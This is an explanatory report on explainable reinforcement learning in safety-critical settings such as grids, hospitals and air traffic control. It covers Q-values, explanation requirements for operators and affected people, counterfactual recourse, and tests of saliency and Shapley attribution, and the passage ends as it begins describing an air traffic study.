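# Explainable, trustworthy and responsible reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems

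## What reinforcement learning does and why its decisions are hard to explain

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer those that lead to higher totals, without being shown the right answer. Engineers have used RL to play board games and StarCraft, steer robot arms, time traffic signals and control fusion reactors. They have tried or proposed it for drug dosing in intensive care, air traffic control, power grids and road vehicles. In several of these uses a bad decision can injure people, so whoever deploys or approves such a system has reason to ask why it acts as it does. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to answer that question, and it has grown quickly.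 *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cutoff.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Theorists describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The notation below follows Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. At step t the agent observes a state Sₜ, such as a set of sensor readings or a patient's chart, and takes an action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent's target is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

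Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now. The action value is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy can act well just by taking the action with the largest Q-value. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. This assumption nearly holds for a chessboard, but it fails for a patient whose chart omits what happened in the ambulance.

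A delivery vehicle at a junction can take a short road over an icy bridge, which takes two steps, or a ring road, which takes four and has no risk of a crash. Each step has a reward of −1, arrival adds 20, a crash adds −100 and ends the trip, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose the policy crosses the bridge at full speed and crashes one time in ten. The crossing is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 7 on average, so the short road is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3 from the junction. The ring road is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 19 = 11.1, so the vehicle should take the ring road.

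If the policy is instead to crawl over the bridge, the penalty for crossing rises from 1 to 3, but the chance of a crash falls to one in a hundred. The expected value of crossing is then 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 − 3 = 15.8, which makes the short road better than the ring road.

| Action at the junction | What the policy does next | Q(junction, action) |
|---|---|---|
| Short road | Crosses the bridge at full speed | 5.3 |
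| Ring road | Drives three more safe steps | 11.1 |
| Short road | Crawls across the bridge | 13.2 |

A real agent starts without these probabilities and has to estimate the values from experience. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, corrects the old estimate a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and α sets how far the estimate moves. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first crash at full speed changes the estimate for that action to 0.1 × (−101) = −10.1. Because the update uses the maximum, the estimate for the short road moves towards 13.2, the value with the best later choice, even while the vehicle is trying worse ones.

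### Where the experience comes from and who acts on the result

The vehicle had to crash to make that one correction. An agent that learns online acts in the real world while it trains, so the vehicle would have to slide off the bridge many times before its estimates settled. Training in a simulator avoids real crashes, but the policy then fits the simulated ice rather than real ice. Offline RL learns from recorded decisions, such as a hospital's treatment logs, without acting in the world during training. But if doctors never tried a certain dose, the records hold no direct evidence of its effect. Some domains rule out online learning. For these, *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that searches for a policy made of readable if-then rules.

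Systems also differ in whether they advise people or act on their own. The AI Clinician learned from intensive-care records to suggest treatment for sepsis, which a doctor may decline. Researchers have since tried out explanations of its suggestions on doctors. A controller for a fusion plasma adjusts the magnets itself, far faster than anyone could read an explanation. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) connects explainability with keeping people in the loop at high levels of automation. Keeping them in the loop is harder when a system acts than when it advises. In practice, though, a recommendation can work much like a command if nobody has time to question it.

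This report covers controllers and decision-support tools of these kinds. Developers also train language models with RL, but the report discusses those models only where a finding about them is relevant to control or advice.

### Why naming the inputs does not explain the action

A table of Q-values for two roads is easy to read. When a problem has too many states for a table, developers use a neural network to estimate the values or the policy, and the decision rule is encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights that are hard to interpret. Image classifiers have the same problem, and researchers in explainable AI have built many tools to address it. RL also makes decisions in sequence, which adds a difficulty that would remain even if the network were perfectly legible.

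Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), trace the field's habit of explaining single outputs to a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that focused early work on classifiers. While a classifier's label is complete once produced, the value of an action in a sequence depends on the states it may lead to, the choices the policy will make there, and an objective that may itself need explaining. Feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, can show which readings led a policy network to pick an action. As Baier and colleagues note, it does not show how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent will handle the consequences.

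The two short-road rows in the table above show the problem. Both have the same state and action at the junction, and a list of influential inputs (the ice warning, the distance) might well be the same too. Yet one is the worst option and the other is the best, only because the vehicle will act differently when it reaches the bridge.

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a car that follows road signs to separate an input's influence on behaviour from its influence on the outcome. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the destination gives 10. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign explains the turn. But the left-hand route is equally long and the return is 8 either way, so the sign does not affect the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. A car that reads the sign there earns 9, and one that guesses earns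 4 on average. An explanation of behaviour alone would give the two signs equal weight, although only the second affects whether the car arrives.

A simple explanation can still be useful because listeners often work out the consequences themselves. If a car stops because "a pedestrian appeared", Krajna and colleagues call that explanation reactive, since it mentions only the present moment. A proactive explanation adds what would have happened otherwise, in this case that the car would have hit the pedestrian. Hardly anyone needs that addition. In chess or Go, however, the benefit of a move may appear only much later, and an unskilled listener cannot work it out. Drug dosing over several days is probably more like Go than like the braking car, even for specialists.

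Listeners usually fill in a purpose. The psychologist Bertram Malle estimated that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions, and *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites this figure as a reason to explain RL agents in the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an exact definition of intention that applies to programs. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. Suppose a surgical robot operates and the patient dies. Guaranteeing the death without surgery would not make not operating just as good, so the robot did not intend the death. By the same test, the vehicle that crawls over the bridge intends an early arrival but not the risk of a crash.

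Inferring such purposes from a trained system is harder than defining them. Yau and colleagues proved that Q-values alone are not generally enough to identify them. In their counterexample, a starting state has two branches, and the best path along either branch earns 2. Both first actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, so an observer cannot tell from the starting state's value which future the agent is heading for. They propose recording, during training, which later states contributed to each estimate.

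The proof does not rule out running the policy forward in a good simulator and watching what happens. However, a forward run shows what will happen, which can differ from the outcomes that training built into the agent's estimates. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. It stopped drawing cards too early, and the recorded futures showed that this was because its estimates overstated the chance of going bust. A policy learned offline from sparse hospital records could be overcautious for an equally bad reason, and a clinician who saw only which inputs were influential could not tell.

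Every Q-value depends on a reward function that somebody wrote. For the vehicle that crosses at full speed, lowering the penalty for a crash from 100 to 20 raises the Q-value of the short road from 5.3 to 12.5, which is now higher than that of the ring road. The preferred road changes at a penalty of about 35, although the ice, the bridge and the odds of a crash stay the same. An explanation that takes the rewards as given would leave out this dependence on the penalty, yet it may be the main thing for a person who lives beside the bridge to know. Setting the penalty is more a value judgement than an engineering one.

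Plans may also change after they have been explained, for example if the vehicle reaches the bridge and it is shut. Baier and colleagues list events missing from the system's model, and later changes of policy, among the open problems that have no precedent in explaining classifiers. Existing methods mostly do not explain behaviour at the level of a plan, between a single action and a whole policy. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues' report on a 2024 research seminar, the organisers complain that many methods either explain isolated actions or summarise an entire policy, often at too high a level to help.

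### Explainable, trustworthy and responsible

The call for reinforcement learning (RL) to be "explainable, trustable and responsible" comes from a survey by Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020). *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorted fifteen studies by the audience each could serve. Nine served only experts, five served the people affected by a system's decisions, and none served regulators, although the survey lists regulators as an audience for explanations. Most of the methods were specific to one task, often a game or a robot. The survey concludes that researchers must address developers, testers, end users and the general public to produce explanations that help people make better choices, and frameworks for RL with all three qualities "that can be deployed in practice".

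The survey leaves the three adjectives undefined. They make different claims.

- **Explainable** is a claim about understanding. A system is explainable to a given person if that person can come to understand correctly why it chose what it chose.
- **Trustworthy** is a claim about warranted reliance. A system is trustworthy if people have good grounds to rely on it for a stated task in stated conditions.
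- **Responsible** is a claim about answerability. A system is in responsible use if identifiable people or organisations answer for its decisions to those affected, which includes giving reasons, hearing objections and putting harm right.

Trustworthiness differs from trust, which is an attitude and can be misplaced. Huber (2024), in a dissertation on RL agents with visual input, writes that users in high-risk domains must know when to rely on an agent, and therefore when not to. People can also understand an agent better without trusting it more. Heuillet and colleagues report a user study in which causal explanations of a game-playing agent made people better at predicting its actions but did not significantly raise their trust in it.

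The vehicle can be explainable but untrustworthy. The policy "Always take the short road and cross at full speed" is easy to understand, but it wrecks one vehicle in ten.

People can have good grounds to rely on a system whose decisions they can't explain, so Krajna and colleagues' claim that trust can come only from explainability is too strong as a claim about warranted reliance. For example, an opaque network might set the fuel valve of a boiler while a separate mechanical cut-off prevents excess pressure whatever the network does. If years of records also cover the full range of loads in which the plant runs, its engineers have good grounds to rely on the network, even if none of them can say why the valve stands at 41% and not 45%. Those grounds come from the cut-off and the records, though an explanation would still help the engineers find faults and notice when conditions have drifted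 out of the recorded range.

A system can be reliable and still fail the people it affects. Suppose a grid operator uses a policy that cuts power to some customers when supply runs short. The policy reliably prevents a general blackout, but it always cuts off the same district because that district is the cheapest to reconnect. The residents never learn why, and the operator has made nobody responsible for hearing their complaints.

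A person can also be answerable for a system's decisions without understanding them. A hospital may name a doctor who answers for every dose its RL system proposes, keep full logs and compensate patients the system harms. If the policy is an opaque neural network, a patient's family can find the responsible doctor and get compensation, but the doctor cannot tell them why the system proposed the harmful dose.

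## Decide who needs an explanation and what they will do with it

A hospital that uses an opaque policy to set drug doses needs to explain it to at least the doctor on duty and, if a dose does harm, the patient's family. The doctor has perhaps two minutes to decide whether to give the proposed dose, while the family has weeks to decide whether to complain. A list of the readings that most influenced the dose might prompt the doctor to recheck a faulty sensor, but it would do little to help the family judge whether the hospital was at fault. Different explanation methods suit different questions, so a team that picks a method before finding out what people need to know may produce an explanation that is correct but useless to them.

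The first task is therefore to write an explanation requirement, a short document that names a person, the choice they face, their options and the time they have, and then states what the explanation must contain. An explanation is actionable if it lets that person make a better choice among those options in that time.

### The users and their choices

Most research on explainable AI ignores who the explanation is for, according to *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders* (Arana-Catania, Sonee and colleagues, 2025), a review of RL in telecoms networks. Five kinds of user are common in safety-critical work. A real requirement would use measured times instead of the typical ones below.

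| User | Choice | Options | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to act on this recommendation | Accept, change or reject it, or call for help | Seconds to hours |
| Developer | What to repair before the next release | Change the reward, data, inputs or training | Days to weeks |
| Safety assessor | Whether to approve the system for a stated use | Approve, set limits, ask for more evidence, refuse | Weeks to months |
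| Incident investigator | What caused an event and what should change | Recommend a repair, retraining, new procedures or withdrawal | Hours for an urgent warning, months for a full report |
| Affected person | Whether to contest a decision or adapt to it | Accept, object, claim compensation, change their own circumstances | Days to weeks, often up to an appeal deadline |

Different audiences ask different questions about the same event. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that developers would ask which parameters or inputs contributed to the failure, so that they could fix it. A member of the public would more likely ask whether the car had failed to recognise a person.

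One person can also fit two rows. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort. They have to override the system when necessary and afterwards explain its failures to tenants or regulators. A manager therefore needs one explanation for deciding when to override the system, and a plainer one to give to tenants or regulators.

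### Six conditions for an actionable explanation

The wording of the definition implies six conditions, and an explanation that fails even one can be useless. The person must still be able to make the "choice" when the explanation arrives. For the choice to be "better" by more than luck, the explanation must be faithful and state its uncertainty. It must also include a comparison with a relevant alternative ("among options"), suggest only changes the person can bring about ("open to them"), and meet a deadline ("in that time").

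Once the delivery vehicle is on the icy bridge, the only choice left is between full speed and a crawl, so explaining why it preferred the short road to the ring road doesn't help a remote supervisor. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses small decision trees to explain the present choice. One tree classifies the current state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, for example critical because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. In a critical state, another tree shows which actions keep the risk below a threshold that the user has set. In a dangerous state, every action's risk exceeds the threshold, so the supervisor would need to know which action is least bad.

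An unfaithful explanation gives no visible sign that it is wrong. For example, a display might attribute a high dose to low blood pressure when the network was responding to the hour of the reading, because the sickest patients in its training records had readings at night. A doctor who checked the blood pressure and found it low would then give the dose with more confidence. Asking doctors whether the display was helpful would not expose the fault. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reports that people can believe they understand a system, and become over-confident, after reading explanations that contain no useful information.

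It matters which alternative an explanation compares the recommended action with, because almost any action looks good compared with doing nothing while a power line overheats. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) argues that operators need to know why an action is better than other feasible ones. Its language-model agents may choose only from a list of feasible actions, and a power-flow calculation checks each plan before execution. Without such a check, an explanation might compare the recommended switch with a breaker that a maintenance crew has locked open.

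Grid operators must make each decision by its Last Time To Decide, which *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines as the deadline minus the action's lead time. After an overload alarm, the deadline is when the heated line expands so far that it disconnects automatically. If that is eight minutes away and a switching action takes five, the operator has three minutes to decide. A method that needs four minutes to simulate possible futures is too slow, however good its output.

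A comparison of predicted outcomes can mislead people who aren't shown how uncertain the predictions are. A sepsis policy learned offline might forecast that 82% of patients survive on a high dose and 79% on a low one. If only nine similar patients in the records received the high dose, the three-point difference is no reason to prefer it, but a doctor who sees only the two percentages cannot know that.

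### Recourse and reachability

Algorithmic recourse is the study of changes that a person can actually make to get a different decision, and it mostly concerns one-off decisions such as loans. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a rejected applicant to be approved, such as a higher income. Recourse is a sequence of actions that would change the applicant's present situation into one the model approves.

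Some counterfactuals cannot be reached by any sequence of actions. Gajcin and Dusparic exclude changes to fixed features such as age or country of origin. They also cite a model that tells someone to get a master's degree while staying the same age. Saulières describes reformulating the search to find the actions that take the least effort rather than the smallest change in the person's data, since a small change in the data may be difficult or impossible to make.

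Methods for one-off decisions often use similarity as a stand-in for reachability. If two applicants' files differ only slightly, the step from one to the other is presumably small. In sequential problems that presumption fails. A chess position with one pawn a square further back looks almost identical to the present one, yet no legal move takes a pawn backwards. *RACCER* (2023), an algorithm that generates counterfactuals for RL, counts actions instead. If the sequence of actions A leads from state x to the counterfactual state, then

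R(x, A) = len(A)

where len(A) is the number of actions, so a lower value means an easier change. The algorithm also favours states that the agent's own policy is likely to reach.

When actions can fail, a state is reachable only with some probability. If a plan has three steps and each has its intended effect 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) therefore sets five requirements for a counterfactual in RL: validity (the agent acts differently in the new state), reachability, recency, plausibility and certainty of outcome. It also matters whether an explanation is about the past or the future. A farmer can do nothing with the knowledge that more rain would not have made the fruit heavier, but can save water if told that more watering will not make it heavier.

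In Gajcin's user study, RACCER's counterfactuals helped people understand an agent better than a baseline method's did. But RACCER struggled with the large number of possible actions in a bike-sharing simulation, and power grids also have many possible actions.

Counting the agent's actions suits an operator who controls the same equipment, but not most affected people. Residents of the district that the grid policy always cuts off could learn from a true explanation that they would keep their power if reconnecting them cost more, but they could not act on this. They could use a rule that exempts streets with registered home-dialysis patients, along with the form and its deadline. A requirement for affected people should therefore measure reachability in steps they can take.

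### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A doctor who disagrees with a recommended dose wants to test a different one, so an explanation of why the recommended dose is best is little help. Miller proposes dropping the recommendation, an approach called Evaluative AI, and illustrates it with two friends. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you intend to do and gives evidence for and against it. Current explainable AI resembles Bluster. Even when it answers "why A rather than B?", it gives only reasons for A.

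In Miller's design, the tool narrows the options, the person chooses which to examine, and the tool then sets out the evidence for and against each choice. A prototype for skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it did best.

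Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. The design is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes and time to explore, and Miller accepts that Bluster can be more useful when time is short. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with recommendations, but were slightly more likely to neglect correct machine output (under-reliance).

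Another objection is that narrowing seven diagnoses to three is already a recommendation of sorts, and a busy doctor may never look at the other four. Withholding an answer also does the most harm where the machine is much better than the person.

In sequential decisions, unlike in diagnosis, the value of an option depends on who makes the later choices. A policy's Q-value assumes that the policy makes them all, but a doctor who overrides today's dose may well choose the next five doses too. The Q-value for the doctor's option then describes a course of treatment that nobody intends to follow. Evidence about a person's own option therefore has to specify who will act afterwards.

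### The AI4REALNET framework

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded project on power grids, railways and air traffic control, and its partners include grid and railway operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's framework. Its main components are the environment in which decisions arise, the process by which people and AI make them, and an assessment of trustworthiness, in which a regulatory officer checks compliance with standards. Eight functions connect these components, including anticipating events, selecting a mode of interaction, learning from the operator's actions and monitoring the AI for anomalies.

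The framework divides work between people and AI in three ways:

- **AI-assisted full human control.** The AI gathers and combines information and may suggest good directions, but a person carries out every action.
- **Joint decision-making.** Both can observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing, when and how.
- **Full AI-based control.** The AI runs simple functions that the operator combines, ideally without looking inside them. After a fault, the system must be able to return detailed control to the operator.

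Operators need different explanations in each mode. An operator in full control needs a comparison of options, while one who takes over after a fault needs a quick account of the current state and of the actions already under way. The operator who takes over may also be out of practice, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues list de-skilling among the risks.

The interface can help operators in four ways. Transparency makes the AI's help interpretable, exploration lets operators investigate the problem themselves, animation prompts them to reflect or contribute, and mirroring shows them patterns in their own decisions so that they notice their biases. The framework also requires the AI to be traceable and auditable, to quantify the uncertainty in its models and data, and to be transparent enough for the operator to understand a decision's long-term impact. It sets no thresholds for these properties.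 Each explanation requirement therefore has to include limits suited to the task, such as how many seconds an operator may spend reading or how wide an error range is acceptable.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, a tool already used in a transmission control room. It offers operators several plans for preventing congestion up to 24 hours ahead, shows the advantages and disadvantages of each, and leaves operators to act, much as Miller proposes. It generates the plans with an optimisation method rather than RL. The assessment found that the tool still needed uncertainty estimates. It also recommended letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which is the part of Miller's design that gives people control.

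The project has since moved towards testing. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the EU's report on progress up to September 2025, lists "what-if" visual tools, 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. According to LF Energy, an open-source continuation called AINETUS gives grid operators recommendations with uncertainty estimates. It also includes failure prediction and an explainability dashboard, according to slides from AI4REALNET (2026).

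*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) lists critical infrastructure among the fields that suit Evaluative AI. This is plausible when control room operators are planning for congestion expected the next afternoon, but they also handle overload alarms, when they may have only a minute or two to explore options.

### Needs that research has served least

Saulières sorts explanation methods by what they explain. In the survey, he counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and 13 that explain a sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment. He does not sort them by user, so matching methods to users' needs takes some interpretation.

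Policy-level methods mainly suit developers and safety assessors, who have to judge behaviour across many situations. Action-level methods suit an operator with one recommendation on the screen. An investigator who has to establish which of forty consecutive decisions led to an accident needs an explanation of the sequence, as does an operator who approves a six-hour plan and has to understand how its steps depend on each other. Of the 13 works on sequences, six compare what happened with an alternative course of events, four pick out the moments or actions that mattered most, and three make the model of the problem readable. One of the 13 marks the time steps that led an agent to lose a game of Pong, which is roughly what an investigator needs, but on a very small scale.

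The count slightly overstates the shortage, because five of the action-level works explain a choice by showing the sequence it leads to. Saulières suspects the imbalance is another legacy of research on classifiers.

Researchers have done even less for affected people. Saulières identifies only one work in RL that draws directly on algorithmic recourse. That work finds states that the agent can reach through its actions, but a patient or resident can seldom take those actions.

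### A requirement for a grid dispatcher

Suppose an alarm at 14:00 shows line 7 at 112% of its rating, and the line will disconnect automatically at 14:08. An RL system recommends opening a breaker at a nearby substation to divert power onto other lines. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* describes how operators give switching directions by telephone. The call, the switching and the change in flows together take five minutes, so the dispatcher must decide by 14:03.

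A battery is another option. It takes up to one minute to start, so it can be started as late as 14:07, but it lasts only 20 minutes. Changing the output of power stations takes 15 minutes, which is too slow alone but fast enough to take over from the battery.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| User | The dispatcher on shift, who has trained on the system and may have other alarms open |
| Choice | Accept or reject one recommended switching action |
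| Options | Accept; reject and use another feasible plan; reject and follow the standing overload procedure |
| Time | Three minutes in total. The explanation appears within 10 seconds and takes at most 45 seconds to read. The screen shows the Last Time To Decide for each option |
| Comparison | A power-flow calculation forecasts the effects of the recommended action, the best feasible alternative and no action. If the dispatcher enters another plan, its forecast appears within 15 seconds |
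| Later steps | Who has to do what next under each option, and by when |
| Reason | The parts of the reward that decided the policy's ranking, and any known safety concern that the reward omits |
| Reachable change | One step that the dispatcher can finish in time and that would change the recommendation or postpone the deadline, or the word "none" |
| Uncertainty | A 90% range for each forecast, and a warning if the grid is outside the system's operating domain |
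| Failure | If the explanation is incomplete after 20 seconds, the screen withdraws the recommendation and shows the standing procedure |
| Record | The inputs, forecasts, text on screen, dispatcher's choice and time of choice |
| Acceptance test | In simulator trials that include wrong recommendations, dispatchers make better decisions with the explanation than with the recommendation alone |

For the alarm at 14:00, a screen that meets the requirement might show this:

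| Option | Decide by | Load on line 7 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the breaker (recommended) | 14:03 | 88% (84–92%) | 8,000 customers in Eastfield depend on a single line |
| Battery, then power stations | 14:07 | 96% (91–101%) | Costs €6,000; about one chance in ten that the overload continues |
| No action | | Line disconnects at 14:08 | Line 9 rises to 124% |

Below the table, two sentences would explain the ranking: "The breaker ranks first because it avoids the €6,000. The ranking does not include the risk of leaving Eastfield on one line." A third would suggest a feasible change: "Starting the battery by 14:03 will probably postpone the switching decision to 14:19."

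The forecasts come from a model of the grid, but the reason for the recommendation has to come from the policy itself. If the screen showed only the forecasts, the dispatcher could assume that the system had weighed the risk to Eastfield. When the screen also shows the reason, a dispatcher who knows that a storm will reach Eastfield within the hour has grounds to reject the recommendation, even if every forecast is correct. Influence scores for the policy's several hundred inputs might help a developer find a fault next week, but the dispatcher has no time to read them.

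If the dispatcher accepts and Eastfield's one remaining line fails at 14:40, an investigator will start from the saved record. The investigator will also need to know which earlier switching decisions, perhaps spread over several hours and two shifts, left the district with so few lines. The dispatcher's page does not cover those decisions, so the investigator's explanation needs its own requirement.

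## Explain a single decision

The dispatcher's screen showed a forecast for each option, a reason drawn from the policy's rewards, and one feasible change. Each comes from a different kind of method, as do the influence scores that the dispatcher had no time to read. All these methods explain one action in one state, but they help answer different questions and require different access to the system.

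All of these explanations must also be faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) breaks faithfulness into two conditions that a tester can check. An explanation's scores must predict what happens when someone changes the inputs, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred in training. The second condition matters because a network's reaction to readings that could never occur together is poor evidence of how it makes decisions in service.

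### Feature attribution

Feature attribution explains an action by scoring how much each input contributed to it. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. One way to compute the scores is to take the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as each input changes slightly. This requires access to the network's weights. Researchers can also blur a patch of the image, or mask an object, and record how much the output changes, which only requires running the policy.

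Changing one input at a time can miss a real influence. Suppose a policy shuts down a pump if either of two alarms sounds, and both are sounding. Silencing one alarm makes no difference, so each would score zero. Shapley values avoid this by considering every subset of the inputs. If F is the set of all inputs and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

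where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins C. The first is a weight, which makes the whole sum equal to the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Each alarm then scores one half.

The formula comes from game theory, where it divides credit among players. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members, where a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties form a majority, so whichever party joins second is decisive. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each scores one third. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the scores must add up to the whole change in output, and an input that never makes a difference must score zero.

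The proof applies only once the analyst has defined v(C), and a policy network cannot take "unknown" as an input. Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters that always agree, and its policy ignores altimeter B and climbs whenever altimeter A reads below 1,000 feet. Both now read 800 feet, and half of all past readings were below 1,000. If the analyst fills in unknown readings at random from past data, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. If the analyst instead fills them in with values consistent with the known readings, B's reading determines A's, and each scores 0.25.

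An engineer who wants to know what happens when altimeter A fails needs the first answer. But to get it, the analyst has to run the policy on pairs of readings that never occur in normal flight, which breaks the second condition for faithfulness. With 30 inputs there are also about a billion subsets, so analysts usually have to approximate.

Analysts also have to say which output they are explaining. It could be the choice of action or the return actually collected, as in the road-sign example, or the agent's own estimate of that return. Beechey and colleagues find that earlier applications of Shapley values to RL often left this unclear and did not explain the return actually collected.

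#### Tests of attribution

Early users of saliency maps in RL seldom checked them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right.

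In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score throughout. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less in every case, by differing amounts, but the maps hardly changed. Nearly identical maps could therefore accompany quite different behaviour. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. They studied only two games and one training algorithm, but their objection to untested claims applies to any heat map.

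Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) later measured faithfulness on a larger scale in *XRL-Bench*, comparing seven attribution methods on four games with numerical inputs and five of those methods on two games with images. Two tests set inputs to zero. If the scores are faithful, the action should change when the highest-scoring inputs are zeroed and stay the same when the lowest-scoring ones are. Two more tests add a little random noise instead. A fifth measures stability, meaning how much the scores change when the inputs barely change.

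The table compares two of the methods on Cart Pole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Which one did better depended on the test. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues devised, computes Shapley values for a set of decision trees trained to imitate the policy. Integrated gradients adds up the network's own gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

| Test on Cart Pole | Better if | TabularSHAP | Integrated gradients |
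|---|---|---|---|
| Same action after zeroing "important" inputs | Lower | 0.134 | 0.260 |
| Same action after zeroing "unimportant" inputs | Higher | 0.960 | 0.837 |
| Change in output after noise on "important" inputs | Higher | 0.452 | 0.654 |
| Change in output after noise on "unimportant" inputs | Lower | 0.522 | 0.311 |
| Instability of the scores | Lower | 30.7 | 13.7 |

TabularSHAP comes out ahead in tests that set inputs to zero, but behind in tests that only add noise to them. Noise on the inputs it ranked as unimportant even changed the output more than noise on the important ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise tests, which they consider imprecise. But the trees that imitate the network may also contribute, since trees that copy a network's actions need not copy the values behind them. The zero tests are also flawed in Cart Pole, where zeros describe a centred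 cart with a still, upright pole. Setting an input to zero therefore replaces the reading with a favourable one instead of removing it.

On Flappy Bird, the other six methods failed even the zeroing tests. The policy kept its action more often when its "important" inputs were set to zero than when its "unimportant" ones were. In that game, doing nothing is the right action about ten times as often as flapping. A dosing policy that rarely changes the dose could cause the same difficulty.

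*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical, then measure how much worse the agent performs. This is closer to what matters in service than a change in a single action, but performance may fall simply because the altered input is unlike anything in training. A team that relies on attribution should therefore run several tests on its own policy, using replacement values that could really occur.

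Attribution has been most convincing as a tool for developers. In a fighting game made by NetEase, where Xiong and colleagues work, a computer player kept repeating a basic attack when it should have moved on to a special one. Attribution scores pointed to an input that marked the special attack as unavailable. Engineers found a programming error behind that input, and the player learned the combination after they fixed it, which confirmed the diagnosis.

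### The air traffic study

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies saliency to a simplified routing task. One simulated aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, from the middle of the top edge to the middle of the bottom edge. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles lies in the centre. At each step the agent turns 5 degrees left or right, or holds its heading. It loses 200 points for entering the zone and 50 for touching the edge of the square, and can gain up to 200 for arriving on target.

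The agent is a small neural network with six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. At each step, the method computes the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input and plots the gradients in a bar chart.

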